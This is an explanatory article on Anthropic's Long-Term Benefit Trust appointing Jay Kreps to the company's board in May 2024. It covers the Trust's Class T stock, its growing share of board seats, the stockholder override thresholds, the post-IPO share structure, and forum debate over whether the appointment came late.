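# The appointment of Jay Kreps to Anthropic's board by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, May 2024

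## What did Anthropic announce in May 2024, and who is Jay Kreps?

On 29 May 2024 the AI company Anthropic announced that Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data-infrastructure company Confluent, had joined its board of directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) had appointed him. Anthropic had set up the Trust the year before as a separate body to help hold the company to its public mission. It also announced that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, among other causes, was leaving the board.

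Anthropic develops large AI models and sells them under the name Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, its main competitor, founded it in 2021. They thought AI might become powerful enough to do great harm, and that they had to build the most advanced models themselves to study how to make it safe. Building such models is expensive, and according to TIME, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the year to May 2024, mostly from Amazon and Google. Safety and revenue can conflict, and at Anthropic they did early on. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* describes the summer of 2022, when chief executive Dario Amodei had a finished chatbot that could have made the company famous but worried about the consequences of releasing it.

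In an American corporation, the people who make such decisions answer to the board of directors, which appoints and oversees the chief executive. Stockholders normally elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations to act with care and loyalty on behalf of the corporation and its owners. Many directors are also paid partly in shares. When Anthropic publicly explained the Trust in September 2023, it argued that all of these mechanisms push directors toward stockholders' financial interests, and that none of them gives the general public any power over a board.

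Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its founding document. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

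This duty binds directors only loosely. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who neglected the mission, and called the legal form "a flexibility, not a mandate". In practice, it makes it harder for stockholders to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit. Directors therefore have some legal protection if they hold back a lucrative model, but face little outside legal pressure to do so.

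The Trust is meant to fill that gap by giving people with no financial stake in Anthropic a say in choosing its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the Trust as outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics that can, over time, elect a majority of the board.

### The board before and after

In May 2024 the Trust could appoint a director to one of the board's five seats. Four seats were filled both before and after the announcement, because one director joined as another left.

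| Director | Position in May 2024 | Before | After | Who elected the director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic | On the board | On the board | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president of Anthropic | On the board | On the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Spark Capital, a venture capital firm | On the board | On the board | Investors holding preferred stock |
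| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy | On the board | Left | Stockholders; which class is unclear |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent | Not on the board | On the board | The Trust |

TIME's reporter had seen a copy of Anthropic's incorporation documents, and the article states clearly that the Trust elected one director and holders of voting stock elected the others. The finer detail in the last column is less certain because it comes from later and less official sources. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists both Amodeis as elected by common stock, the ordinary shares that founders and employees usually hold, and Razavi as elected by voting preferred stock, the kind that investors usually buy.

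That describes the board of October 2026, but it fits what Anthropic wrote in 2023 about creating a seat for investors in its Series C and later funding rounds. The evidence is thinner for Daniela Amodei's seat in 2024. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a critical essay published shortly before the announcement, believed that common stockholders had originally controlled it but could not recall a clean source. The evidence is weaker still for Muehlhauser's seat, as another commenter there had only a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy had the right to fill it until the Trust took it over.

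Kreps replaced Muehlhauser by headcount, but the two men held different seats. The two pieces of news came out together, so it is natural to take Kreps for Muehlhauser's direct replacement, as at least one commenter under Stein-Perlman's essay did. After OpenAI's directors fired their chief executive in November 2023 and then had to take him back, journalists asked Anthropic about its own arrangements. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, a spokesperson put the Trust's share at "presently one of five seats". Muehlhauser was still a director then. Kreps therefore filled a seat that had been empty, and Muehlhauser's departure emptied a different one. Anthropic left that seat vacant for the time being, which some observers complained about.

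Anthropic said Muehlhauser left to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser was more specific, saying that being a director of an AI company conflicted with Open Philanthropy's advocacy on AI policy. The two organisations had other ties that could raise similar questions. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped build Open Philanthropy and stayed on its board, is married to Daniela Amodei. Explaining his departure from the organisation's staff in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky wrote that it would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, particularly because of the marriage. All this makes a wish for more distance easy to believe, but it doesn't show that anyone pushed Muehlhauser out.

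Muehlhauser had been the only outside director whose day job dealt with AI risk. After he left, the board consisted of two founders, one investor and one software executive.

### Why Kreps counts as the first

Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Kreps. The claim that he was the Trust's first appointee comes from TIME, which reported on 30 May that the Trust had elected "its first member of the company's board". Anthropic did not say this in its announcement.

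There is good reason to accept it. The Trust had only one seat to fill, and the four existing directors all held stockholders' seats. There was also little time for an earlier appointment. According to Anthropic's 2023 explanation, an earlier version of the Trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" written into investment documents in 2021, was not due to elect a director until 2023. Years later, when the founding trustees Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson stepped down, Anthropic published a statement in which Trust chair Neil Buddy Shah thanked them for their work in appointing directors "like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings". Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, joined after Kreps, and Shah named no earlier appointee.

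### Kreps's career up to the appointment

Kreps made his name with software that most people use every day without knowing it. In the late 2000s he worked on data systems at the professional network LinkedIn, where he became lead architect for data and infrastructure, according to a biography by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital (2019). In a letter that Confluent published on the day of its stock-market listing in 2021, Kreps recalled that LinkedIn had plenty of ways to store data but lacked a way to connect all its applications and databases so that each could react immediately to what happened in the others.

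Kreps, Jun Rao and Neha Narkhede spent years trying existing products and reading computer science papers, found nothing that met their needs, and built a system called Kafka. In rough terms, a program publishes a record of each event to a shared stream, and any other program that needs the information reads it from there. LinkedIn was soon running billions of messages through Kafka. The team made it open source, so anyone could use and modify the code, and gave it to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports such projects.

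The three created Kafka in 2011 and formed Confluent in 2014 with about $500,000 from LinkedIn, as NBC Chicago reported, and by 2020 investors valued the company at $4.5 billion. Confluent sells companies the software and services they need to run Kafka at scale. First Round Review's *What nobody tells engineers about becoming a CEO* traces Kreps's path from engineer to head of a listed company, and describes at length the years he spent pushing Confluent toward a cloud product against widespread opposition. That episode is perhaps the closest his career has come to testing whether he would hold an unpopular position inside a company, though the position was commercial.

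Kreps was still running Confluent when he joined Anthropic's board. He signed Confluent's *DEF 14A*, the annual meeting notice sent to stockholders in April 2024, as chief executive and chairman. He already knew a company where voting power was not proportional to ownership. According to the same document, each of Confluent's Class B shares carried ten votes, which gave that class about three-quarters of the votes with less than a quarter of the shares.

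The Trust picked someone with a strong record in engineering, open-source software and selling to large companies. Kreps does not appear to have said anything in public about the dangers of AI before May 2024. A remark in an interview or conference talk could easily have escaped notice, but he was not known for an interest in AI risk.

When Kreps did talk about AI, he talked about products. In 2023, when Confluent announced partnerships with database companies such as MongoDB and Pinecone, he called data streaming "foundational technology for the future of AI". The advertised topics of an interview that November, Tech Disruptors' *Confluent CEO on the Motion to Fast-Data World* (2023), included early AI workloads, the origins of Kafka and the future of software architecture. VentureBeat's *Confluent launches plug and play offering to accelerate realtime streaming AI* covers a keynote in Bengaluru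 in which Kreps and colleagues presented a tool to make it easier for developers to use AI models on live data. These comments are what one would expect from the head of an infrastructure company in those years, and they aren't evidence of how he would vote if Anthropic had to choose between a launch and a delay.

### The reasons given for the choice

Anthropic made its own case for Kreps in two sentences of the announcement, both about business, with no mention of safety. It said his experience building and scaling technology companies would matter as it prepared for its "next phase of growth". It also said his knowledge of data infrastructure and open-source development would help it build products for a growing base of enterprise customers, meaning companies and other large organisations.

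Daniela Amodei also began by citing his experience in scaling technical businesses, serving customers and leading fast-growing teams. She then credited Kreps with a "commitment to ensuring AI is developed and deployed responsibly". This is the only time anyone at Anthropic attributed a view about AI safety to Kreps personally, and she gave no example of that commitment. Given his public record, she was presumably relying on private conversations.

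Shah's statement matters most because he chaired the trust that appointed Kreps. He was also chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. He expected Kreps to guide Anthropic "through the scale that is to come" while upholding its founding commitment to safe and trustworthy AI. Shah presented help with growth as Kreps's contribution, and safety as an existing commitment that Kreps would uphold. He did not explain what the trustees had been looking for, whom else they had considered or how they had voted. Anthropic had disclosed a little more about the selection of the trustees themselves, which it said followed a year-long search and interview process.

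Kreps's own statement is the most safety-minded of the four. He listed "groundbreaking safety research" among Anthropic's achievements, alongside its language model and its success in hiring, and wrote that its "human-centered approach" fitted his values. He looked forward to working with the leadership and the Trust as they expanded the business, built AI "that enterprises can trust" and raised standards for responsible deployment. The phrase "that enterprises can trust" is ambiguous. In Confluent's 2023 announcement, Kreps had spoken of "trustworthy" data streams, meaning something like accurate and up to date. A business customer can trust a system in that sense even if nobody has checked whether it is dangerous. Responsible deployment is closer to the Trust's purpose, but Kreps did not say what he would count as irresponsible.

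Companies nearly always introduce new directors in the language of growth, so the announcement is weak evidence of what the trustees discussed in private. Anthropic also has an argument for why a commercial director might serve the mission. In its 2023 explanation, it said that safety research depends on having frontier models, that commercial success helps pay for them, and that profit and public benefit do not conflict in most daily decisions. On a hard question, management might also listen more to someone who had built a large software company than to a specialist in AI risk who had never run one.

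Still, Kreps's appointment fits awkwardly with the Trust's stated role. In the same explanation, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees were to focus mainly on extreme events, for instance by making sure that leaders had reason to test new models for catastrophic risks before racing them to market. The qualifications that Anthropic and Shah described in any detail all concern ordinary commercial strategy, and a venture capital investor filling a stockholders' seat could have proposed him for the same reasons.

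## How does the Trust get its power over the board, and who can take it away?

The Trust could put Kreps on the board because it alone owns Anthropic's Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors and very little else. How much power that right gives the Trust depends on how many seats it covers at a given time and on who can change the documents that grant it.

### Class T stock

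Anthropic first planned a Long-Term Benefit Committee in 2021, then spent two years reworking the idea with outside lawyers, who also looked for loopholes. When the Series C funding round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock and gave all of it to the Trust, guaranteeing it a voice on the board. The same round created a board seat for investors.

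Shares in a company normally carry both votes and a financial claim on its profits and assets. Class T shares carry votes, but Morley and colleagues describe their financial claim as very small, since the shares are few and their economic rights are limited. The trustees therefore gain little or nothing from the stock if Anthropic rushes out a lucrative model.

The right to remove directors probably matters as much as the right to elect them, because a director who neglects the mission can lose their seat. But trustees don't give directors orders. Directors elected by the Trust have the same legal duties as the rest of the board, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make the important decisions.

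Class T also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions. One provision of the 2023 certificate, in effect from July 2024, requires Anthropic to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total voting power. According to loops, who read the September 2026 version, the Trust also gets notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable AI model. Notice doesn't give the Trust a veto, but five days may be long enough for its directors to stop a deal if they hold a majority of the board. A minority could mostly just use the time to argue against it.

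According to Morley and colleagues, a separate agreement lets trustees ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense that far exceeds the benefit. The right is broad on paper, but trustees have to know what to ask for, and they don't work at the company.

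### The trustees, and who can take them to court

In an ordinary trust, a trustee looks after property for a beneficiary. If a parent leaves money in trust for a child, the child can sue a trustee who misuses it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows to exist for a stated aim without any beneficiaries. Its aim mirrors Anthropic's own, and its trustees must make sure that the company responsibly strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation.

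The Trust Agreement gives the power to enforce the trust's terms to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. This is awkward because the trustees are supposed to be independent of some of the parties who can take them to court.

The clause seems likely to be a common feature of Delaware purpose trusts that matters only if the trustees break the Trust's own rules. Some critics suspected that it would let investors disable the Trust. The rule to "responsibly balance" is vague, so a stockholder who thought the trustees had ignored investors altogether could at least threaten a lawsuit.

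Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the sitting trustees now elect their successors. The Trust has five voting seats, plus an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution with a narrow role in keeping the Trust under Delaware law. Terms last one year, so each trustee needs the others' support every year to stay.

The trustees must also consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but Anthropic has no formal veto over the choice. In a later announcement of a new trustee, Anthropic described the Trust as advising the board and leadership as well as selecting directors, though this advice is not binding.

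### How one seat became three

The Trust's share of the board grew in steps. TIME reported in May 2024 that the Trust controlled one seat and would control two in July and three in November. Critics had been asking for this schedule, so commenters quickly quoted it under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

The 2023 certificate set the last step by a formula. It would come on the earlier of two dates:

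- 24 May 2027
- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total

The first date was a fallback, matching Anthropic's promise that the Trust would elect a majority within four years however little money the company raised. The second date depended on fundraising, which went much faster than the four-year schedule. The board must have made its determination in March 2024, eight months before November 2024. That fits TIME's figure of $7 billion raised in the year to May. It also fits a later reading of the certificate, according to which a threshold due to rise one year after the final step had risen by late 2025.

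November 2024 is therefore a sound date for the Trust's right to choose a majority of the board, although it is calculated from a schedule reported in advance. This means the countdown to that right had already begun when the trustees picked Kreps. They were choosing one director out of five, and about six months later they would be able to choose three. The directors who had started the countdown all held stockholders' seats, because the Trust had not yet elected anyone.

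Anthropic phased in the Trust's power because it believed that young companies work best with few overseers but need more checks as they grow and have more effect on everyone else. A gradual start also left room to correct a structure that nobody had tried before.

The table shows how the number of seats grew. Under the certificate, changes affecting the Trust need the approval of at least 75% of the board. The last column gives the smallest number of Trust-elected directors who would have to agree to such a change if every seat were filled.

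| Period | Seats the Trust could fill | Trust-elected votes needed for a 75% board vote |
|---|---|---|
| Until July 2024 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| From July 2024 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| From November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| By October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3, if the rule still applied |

A vacancy makes it unclear how many votes the 75% requires. Just after Kreps joined and Muehlhauser left, only four of the five seats were filled. The other three directors could have approved a change without Kreps if the 75% meant serving directors, but they would have needed his vote if it meant all five seats.

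Even with three of the five seats, the Trust's directors didn't control every board decision. Between the 2023 certificate and the March 2025 version, Anthropic added a clause about matters listed in a private contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement. Board approval of those matters could require either the vote of the investors' director or the votes of 61% of serving directors, and three out of five is only 60%.

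One reader worried that the list might include dismissing the chief executive, which would have been a serious limit on the Trust's power, but the contract was not public then. According to loops, the clause was gone by September 2026, though the investors' director probably kept some powers under the contract. The chief executive gets an extra vote to break ties if he is a director without a conflict of interest.

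### Changing the Trust without its consent

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to fix it. Morley and colleagues list three ways to make a change that materially alters the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree, but only before the Trust gains the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders approves the change, with or without the trustees.

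The time limit on the second route makes sense, because once the trustees can pick most of the directors, requiring the directors' agreement is no longer much of a check on the trustees. The third route is the one that worries critics, and Anthropic openly described it as a "failsafe". The certificate lets stockholders reach the necessary supermajority in either of two ways.

One route is a single vote that counts all voting power. Its threshold rose from 75% to 85% around November 2025, a year after the final phase-in date. The other route requires different groups of stockholders to each approve in a separate vote. As of late 2025, the thresholds were 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the remaining voting preferred stock.

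Amazon and Google had supplied most of the recent money, but they could not have done this because neither holds voting shares. The founders mattered much more. Dario Amodei has said that the seven founders own roughly equal stakes. If so, five hold about 71% of the founders' shares and six hold about 86%, so six would have to agree in the separate votes, and any two could block them.

The seven founders could probably block the single count too. Amodei reportedly owned about 2% of Anthropic in 2026, so if the others held similar stakes, the seven had roughly 14% of all shares. Their share of the votes must have been larger, since Amazon's and Google's shares carry none. More than 15% is enough to block an 85% vote. But the founders couldn't reach 85% by themselves, or win the separate votes without the preferred holders. Overriding the trustees would plausibly have taken nearly all the founders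 and most of the voting investors.

That is reassuring if the danger is a hostile investor, but less so if founders and investors both want to launch a model and the trustees don't.

People who have read the certificates disagree about whether they contain this override. Readers of the 2023 and March 2025 versions took the thresholds to be the requirements for overruling the Trust. One of these readers also noticed a provision that seemed to protect the holder of Class T for as long as the stock exists, but thought this reading was "crazy" and probably a misunderstanding. loops found nothing in the September 2026 certificate that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Class T can be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of both the Trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock. On this reading, any means of dismantling the Trust must be in the Trust Agreement.

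These readings are of different versions, and none is a lawyer's formal opinion. Still, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement described an override by stockholders alone, and wrote that the Trust Agreement, the certificate and the related contracts share one set of amendment rules. They are unlikely to have been mistaken about this, so stockholders probably did have an override in 2024, and the certificate alone was a poor guide to how it worked.

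The certificate refers to a Voting Agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party, and loops speculated that it might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. No outsider could have ruled this out in 2024, because the agreement was unpublished.

### The structure after the stock-market listing

Anthropic has since restructured much of this, and the arrangements it proposed in October are no longer just a plan, because its public offering is complete. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, with trading to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised at $81.3 billion. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) cites the company's closing notice and final prospectus to confirm that the offering closed.

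There are now five classes of common stock, and only one was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out what each of them does:

| Class | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other stockholders | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one |
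| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The board has seven seats, four of them for Class T directors. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote decides the other three if a majority of the founders agree. If not, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders' percentage shouldn't be added to or compared with the Trust's, because they apply to different votes. The Trust has no general vote, and the founders have no vote in the regular election of Class T directors.

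Investors lost the most from this change. In 2023 they had received a seat that only they could fill, and now the founders can outvote every other stockholder on every seat the Trust doesn't control.

The Trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning a listed company in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Such companies are exempt from some of the usual requirements. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee that handles board nominations, which would otherwise have had to be independent.

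A new provision limits the Trust's power to choose or remove one of its four directors, the "designated" director. When the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. The provision appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology site TechCrunch.

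The Trust's majority is four seats out of seven, so losing one would end it. The committee and the employees can overrule the Trust on one of those four. Mowshowitz (2026) probably means this when he concludes, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's 2023 account of how the Trust would choose directors includes no such check. The trustees who appointed Kreps had only one seat to fill, but they apparently faced fewer constraints in filling it.

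Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. If so, it would normally have to do this through the directors it appoints. Popular AI notes that, according to the S-1, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

The founders' special share is temporary, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. According to KSL, the board will also split at that point into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace the whole board at once. If the Trust loses its Class T stock to somebody who isn't bound by the mission, the directors must still follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

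Outsiders could not read the Trust Agreement when the Trust chose Kreps, and loops was still asking for its publication on 7 October 2026. Anthropic filed it with its S-1 less than three weeks later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the filing's 33 exhibits, along with an investors' rights agreement and five charter and bylaw documents.

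The old 75% and 85% thresholds may no longer apply, because so many of the documents are new. If a supermajority of general voting power can still override the Trust, the listing has changed who can assemble one. No one can do it without the founders' 50.1%, and the founders would need only about 35% more to reach 85%. Two of the new exhibits bring them slightly closer by giving Dario Amodei the votes of two charities that own Anthropic stock.

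## Was the appointment late, and how was it received?

The Trust filled its first seat five to eight months later than Anthropic seems to have planned, though it probably missed no legal deadline. Critics called the appointment late, and an Anthropic employee later denied that it was. Both had a point, because they meant different things by "late". An appointment can miss a contractual deadline, come after the date the company expected, or come some time after the body making it gained the right to do so.

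### What Anthropic had led people to expect

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives 2023 as the earliest possible year for the old committee's first director, not as a promise. Anthropic replaced that committee with the Trust.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (17 July 2023) gave the clearest forecast, that the Trust "will elect a fifth member of the board this fall". Anthropic had given the reporter, Dylan Matthews, an early look at the Trust, and its general counsel had talked to Matthews, so the forecast presumably came from the company. But Matthews didn't attribute it to anyone, and Anthropic's own explanation two months later set a deadline only for the Trust to elect a majority of the board.

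Matthews also reported that Muehlhauser represented the Series A investors. The Trust would take over Muehlhauser's seat and Daniela Amodei's as Anthropic reached certain milestones.

The Trust had the right to fill the fifth seat by the autumn of 2023. Morley and colleagues wrote on 28 October that it would initially elect one of the five directors. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, wrote that the plan had been for the Trust to elect someone in September 2023, but he cited no source for the month. The Trust may have only gained the right in September, without a plan to use it that month.

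Stein-Perlman had just obtained the certificate and its past versions from the State of Delaware, partly to find a reason for the delay. He found none, and he reported no clause requiring the Trust to elect anyone by a given date. The Trust Agreement could have contained such a clause, but nobody seems to have pointed to one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Investment documents provide for a committee that will elect no director before 2023 |
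| 17 July 2023 | Vox reports that the Trust will elect a fifth director in the autumn |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic explains the Trust and gives no date for its first election |
| By 28 October 2023 | The Trust has the right to fill one of five seats |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves the Trust |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves the Trust |
| 27 May 2024 | Stein-Perlman asks in public whether the Trust has elected anyone |
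| 29 May 2024 | Anthropic announces Kreps |

Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* doesn't mention a schedule or a delay, and the company doesn't seem to have explained the wait since then. There are plausible innocent reasons for it. Anthropic had spent a year searching for the trustees, and eight months for a director isn't slow by comparison.

The Trust was also losing members. Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's board crisis also happened during the search, and may have made everyone more careful about who should oversee an AI company. A former management consultant later suggested on LessWrong that a good candidate may first have to sell shares in a competitor or wait out a quiet period after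 a government job. Nobody has shown that any of this delayed Kreps's appointment.

The delay probably did the Trust little harm. One director out of five couldn't have outvoted the others, but would have seen the board's papers and could have argued with the other directors.

### The essay published two days earlier

Until the announcement, the public couldn't tell whether the Trust had elected a director. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on 27 May, Stein-Perlman quoted Vox's forecast and noted that Anthropic hadn't said whether the election had happened or who was on the board or the Trust.

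He worried mainly that stockholders could override the trustees. He wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, explain how the Trust's powers could change, commit to announcing any changes, and say whether and when the Trust had elected directors. If Anthropic didn't publish the agreement, an auditor could read it and publish an impression of it. He objected to the secrecy and wasn't asking for the strongest possible Trust. He accepted that some other group might need power over it in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

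Stein-Perlman also took the secrecy as a sign that the Trust was weak. Anthropic often cited the Trust as a reason to believe that it would put safety ahead of profit, and publishing the details would have supported this if they were good. He could hardly imagine publication hurting Anthropic unless they were weak. He added that stockholders might never need to use an override, because trustees who knew about it might avoid provoking them.

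That suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Companies keep contracts private by default, sometimes because the other parties want privacy and sometimes because their own lawyers see no benefit in publishing. Stein-Perlman read the certificate two weeks later, found no major problems, and called this "a small positive update".

Some readers objected to the word "powerless". One argued that law and politics constrain nearly every institution, and that a body that can appoint a growing number of directors has real power unless a simple majority of stockholders can overrule it. Another reader replied that OpenAI's board also had the formal power to fire its chief executive, but that this hadn't helped it much in practice.

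### The argument about timing

After the news of Kreps's appointment, Stein-Perlman wrote that he was glad the Trust had elected someone, but he still wanted to know whether it had done so on schedule.

One commenter under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was about 75% confident that something like this had happened: the appointment was behind schedule, and Anthropic announced it when it did to save face and head off bad publicity from the essay. After another reader reacted sceptically, the commenter added a guess that the appointment itself had been "in the works for a while". That limited the accusation to the timing of the announcement, and the sceptical reader mostly dropped the objection.

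Another reply attributed the timing to coincidence or to questions inside Anthropic, and noted that the announcement came just before TIME's articles. Those articles are the more likely explanation. TIME's reporter had interviewed Anthropic's leaders and seen its incorporation documents, so the company knew that a long article about its governance was coming, and an empty Trust seat would have looked bad in it. An essay published on a Monday is very unlikely to have produced a new director by Wednesday, and at most sped up the announcement.

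One reader thought the essay had influenced TIME's reporting, because TIME directly addressed Stein-Perlman's worry that Amazon and Google might overrule the Trust. That is possible, but the reporter could also have found the issue in the documents, and Anthropic itself had described the stockholders' "failsafe" in 2023.

The suspicious commenter also complained that Anthropic had promised a fifth director but still had four. The board stayed at four only because Muehlhauser had left a different seat. The Trust was due to gain its second seat in July, and Stein-Perlman thought this explained why nobody had replaced Muehlhauser for the few weeks in between.

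### The wish for a safety specialist

Another commenter wasn't suspicious about Muehlhauser's departure but wished that a safety-focused director had taken the empty seat. Stein-Perlman became similarly concerned after learning that both Matheny and Christiano had left the Trust. He considered them its two AI safety experts, and nobody had replaced them by 31 May. He called it "maybe quite concerning" if the Trust had lost them permanently while also "putting non-AI-safety people on the board". He was also disappointed that he hadn't heard from Anthropic sooner about Matheny's departure.

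This criticism is more serious than the one about timing, because when Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment, neither the Trust nor the part of the board it had chosen included anyone who worked mainly on the technical dangers of AI. The remaining trustees, Shah, Bahl and Robinson, ran a global health organisation, a development charity and an effective altruism organisation. They could have taken advice from specialists, though, and Christiano was still a trustee for most of the period when the search must have taken place.

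The complaint came up again in 2025, when the Trust chose Reed Hastings. Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, shared the news on LessWrong in *Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Shortform* and welcomed Hastings's experience in business and philanthropy. Several readers asked whether Hastings had ever said anything about catastrophic risk.

### What Stein-Perlman took back

Stein-Perlman softened much of his criticism within weeks. After TIME published the schedule for the Trust's seats, he no longer cared about seeing the milestones behind it. An outside adviser reassured him about the enforcement clause, though he remained "somewhat suspicious". In a comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he tentatively called the voting thresholds for changing the Trust "super reasonable".

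When he revisited his original concerns after reading the certificate, he still didn't know why the election had taken so long or how the trustees had chosen Kreps. But his remaining requests didn't cover either point. He now wanted Anthropic to announce major changes to the Trust promptly, and to publish the Trust Agreement or let someone he trusted read it. Even this wasn't a high priority for him. He was mostly annoyed that Anthropic "brags" about the Trust without having shown that the Trust deserves it.

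Anthropic became more open about membership by listing its directors and trustees on a main page of its website, along with the dates Matheny and Christiano left. Stein-Perlman responded with "hooray", since outsiders could now expect to learn of changes quickly.

### Had anyone set a date?

The most direct defence of the Trust's pace came around the autumn of 2025. A critic on LessWrong had written that the Trust made its board appointments long after it was supposed to. An Anthropic employee, probably Hatfield-Dodds, replied that there was no "supposed to" date. The employee thought the critic was counting from the first day the Trust could legally appoint someone, and that taking a few months to find the right person was fine. The employee had spent about a decade on nonprofit boards and the committees that appoint them, and was frustrated by how little the forum's discussions reflected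 how such bodies normally work.

The critic agreed that there was no set date and called the original wording "sloppy", but still thought the delay had been much longer than a few months and found this somewhat concerning.

The employee seems to be right on the question of obligation. Anthropic's public documents gave the Trust a right to one seat and let the trustees decide when to use it. The suspicious commenter of May 2024 wrote that Anthropic might have violated a "past commitment", but that phrase is too strong for an unattributed line in a news article.

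The employee's reply doesn't address Vox's forecast, though. Anthropic had apparently let a journalist expect a director that autumn, and when the autumn passed, it didn't say that the plan had changed. That November, its spokesperson counted one board seat as the Trust's. The Trust did have the right to fill that seat, but a reader could easily have concluded that it had already done so. Anthropic can still be criticized for missing its own informal estimate by several months and, more seriously, for not saying so, which would have taken one sentence.

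The Trust was also slow to fill its later seats. It gained a second seat in July 2024 and didn't fill it until it chose Hastings in 2025. It gained the right to a majority in November 2024, but Anthropic didn't announce until April 2026 that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority. Repeated delays are harder to attribute to a careful search than a single delay would be.

### Reaction outside the forum

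Very few people seem to have noticed the appointment. TIME gave Kreps one sentence in a long article about Anthropic's structure, and Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Welcomes Jay Kreps to Board of Directors* largely rewrote the press release. Even programmers, who knew Kreps's work best, may have shown little interest. Plushcap's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* (2024), an entry in a database of company blog posts, lists no points for the announcement on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. This is weak evidence, since such a database could easily miss a discussion.

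No investor or scholar of corporate governance appears to have commented publicly on Kreps in May or June 2024. TIME quoted two outside experts, but they discussed Anthropic's governance structure. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who had advised Anthropic on its early design, had "great hopes" for it and warned that even the best designs sometimes fail. Daniel Colson, who heads the AI Policy Institute, a research group, thought it better than OpenAI's but believed only binding government rules would be adequate.

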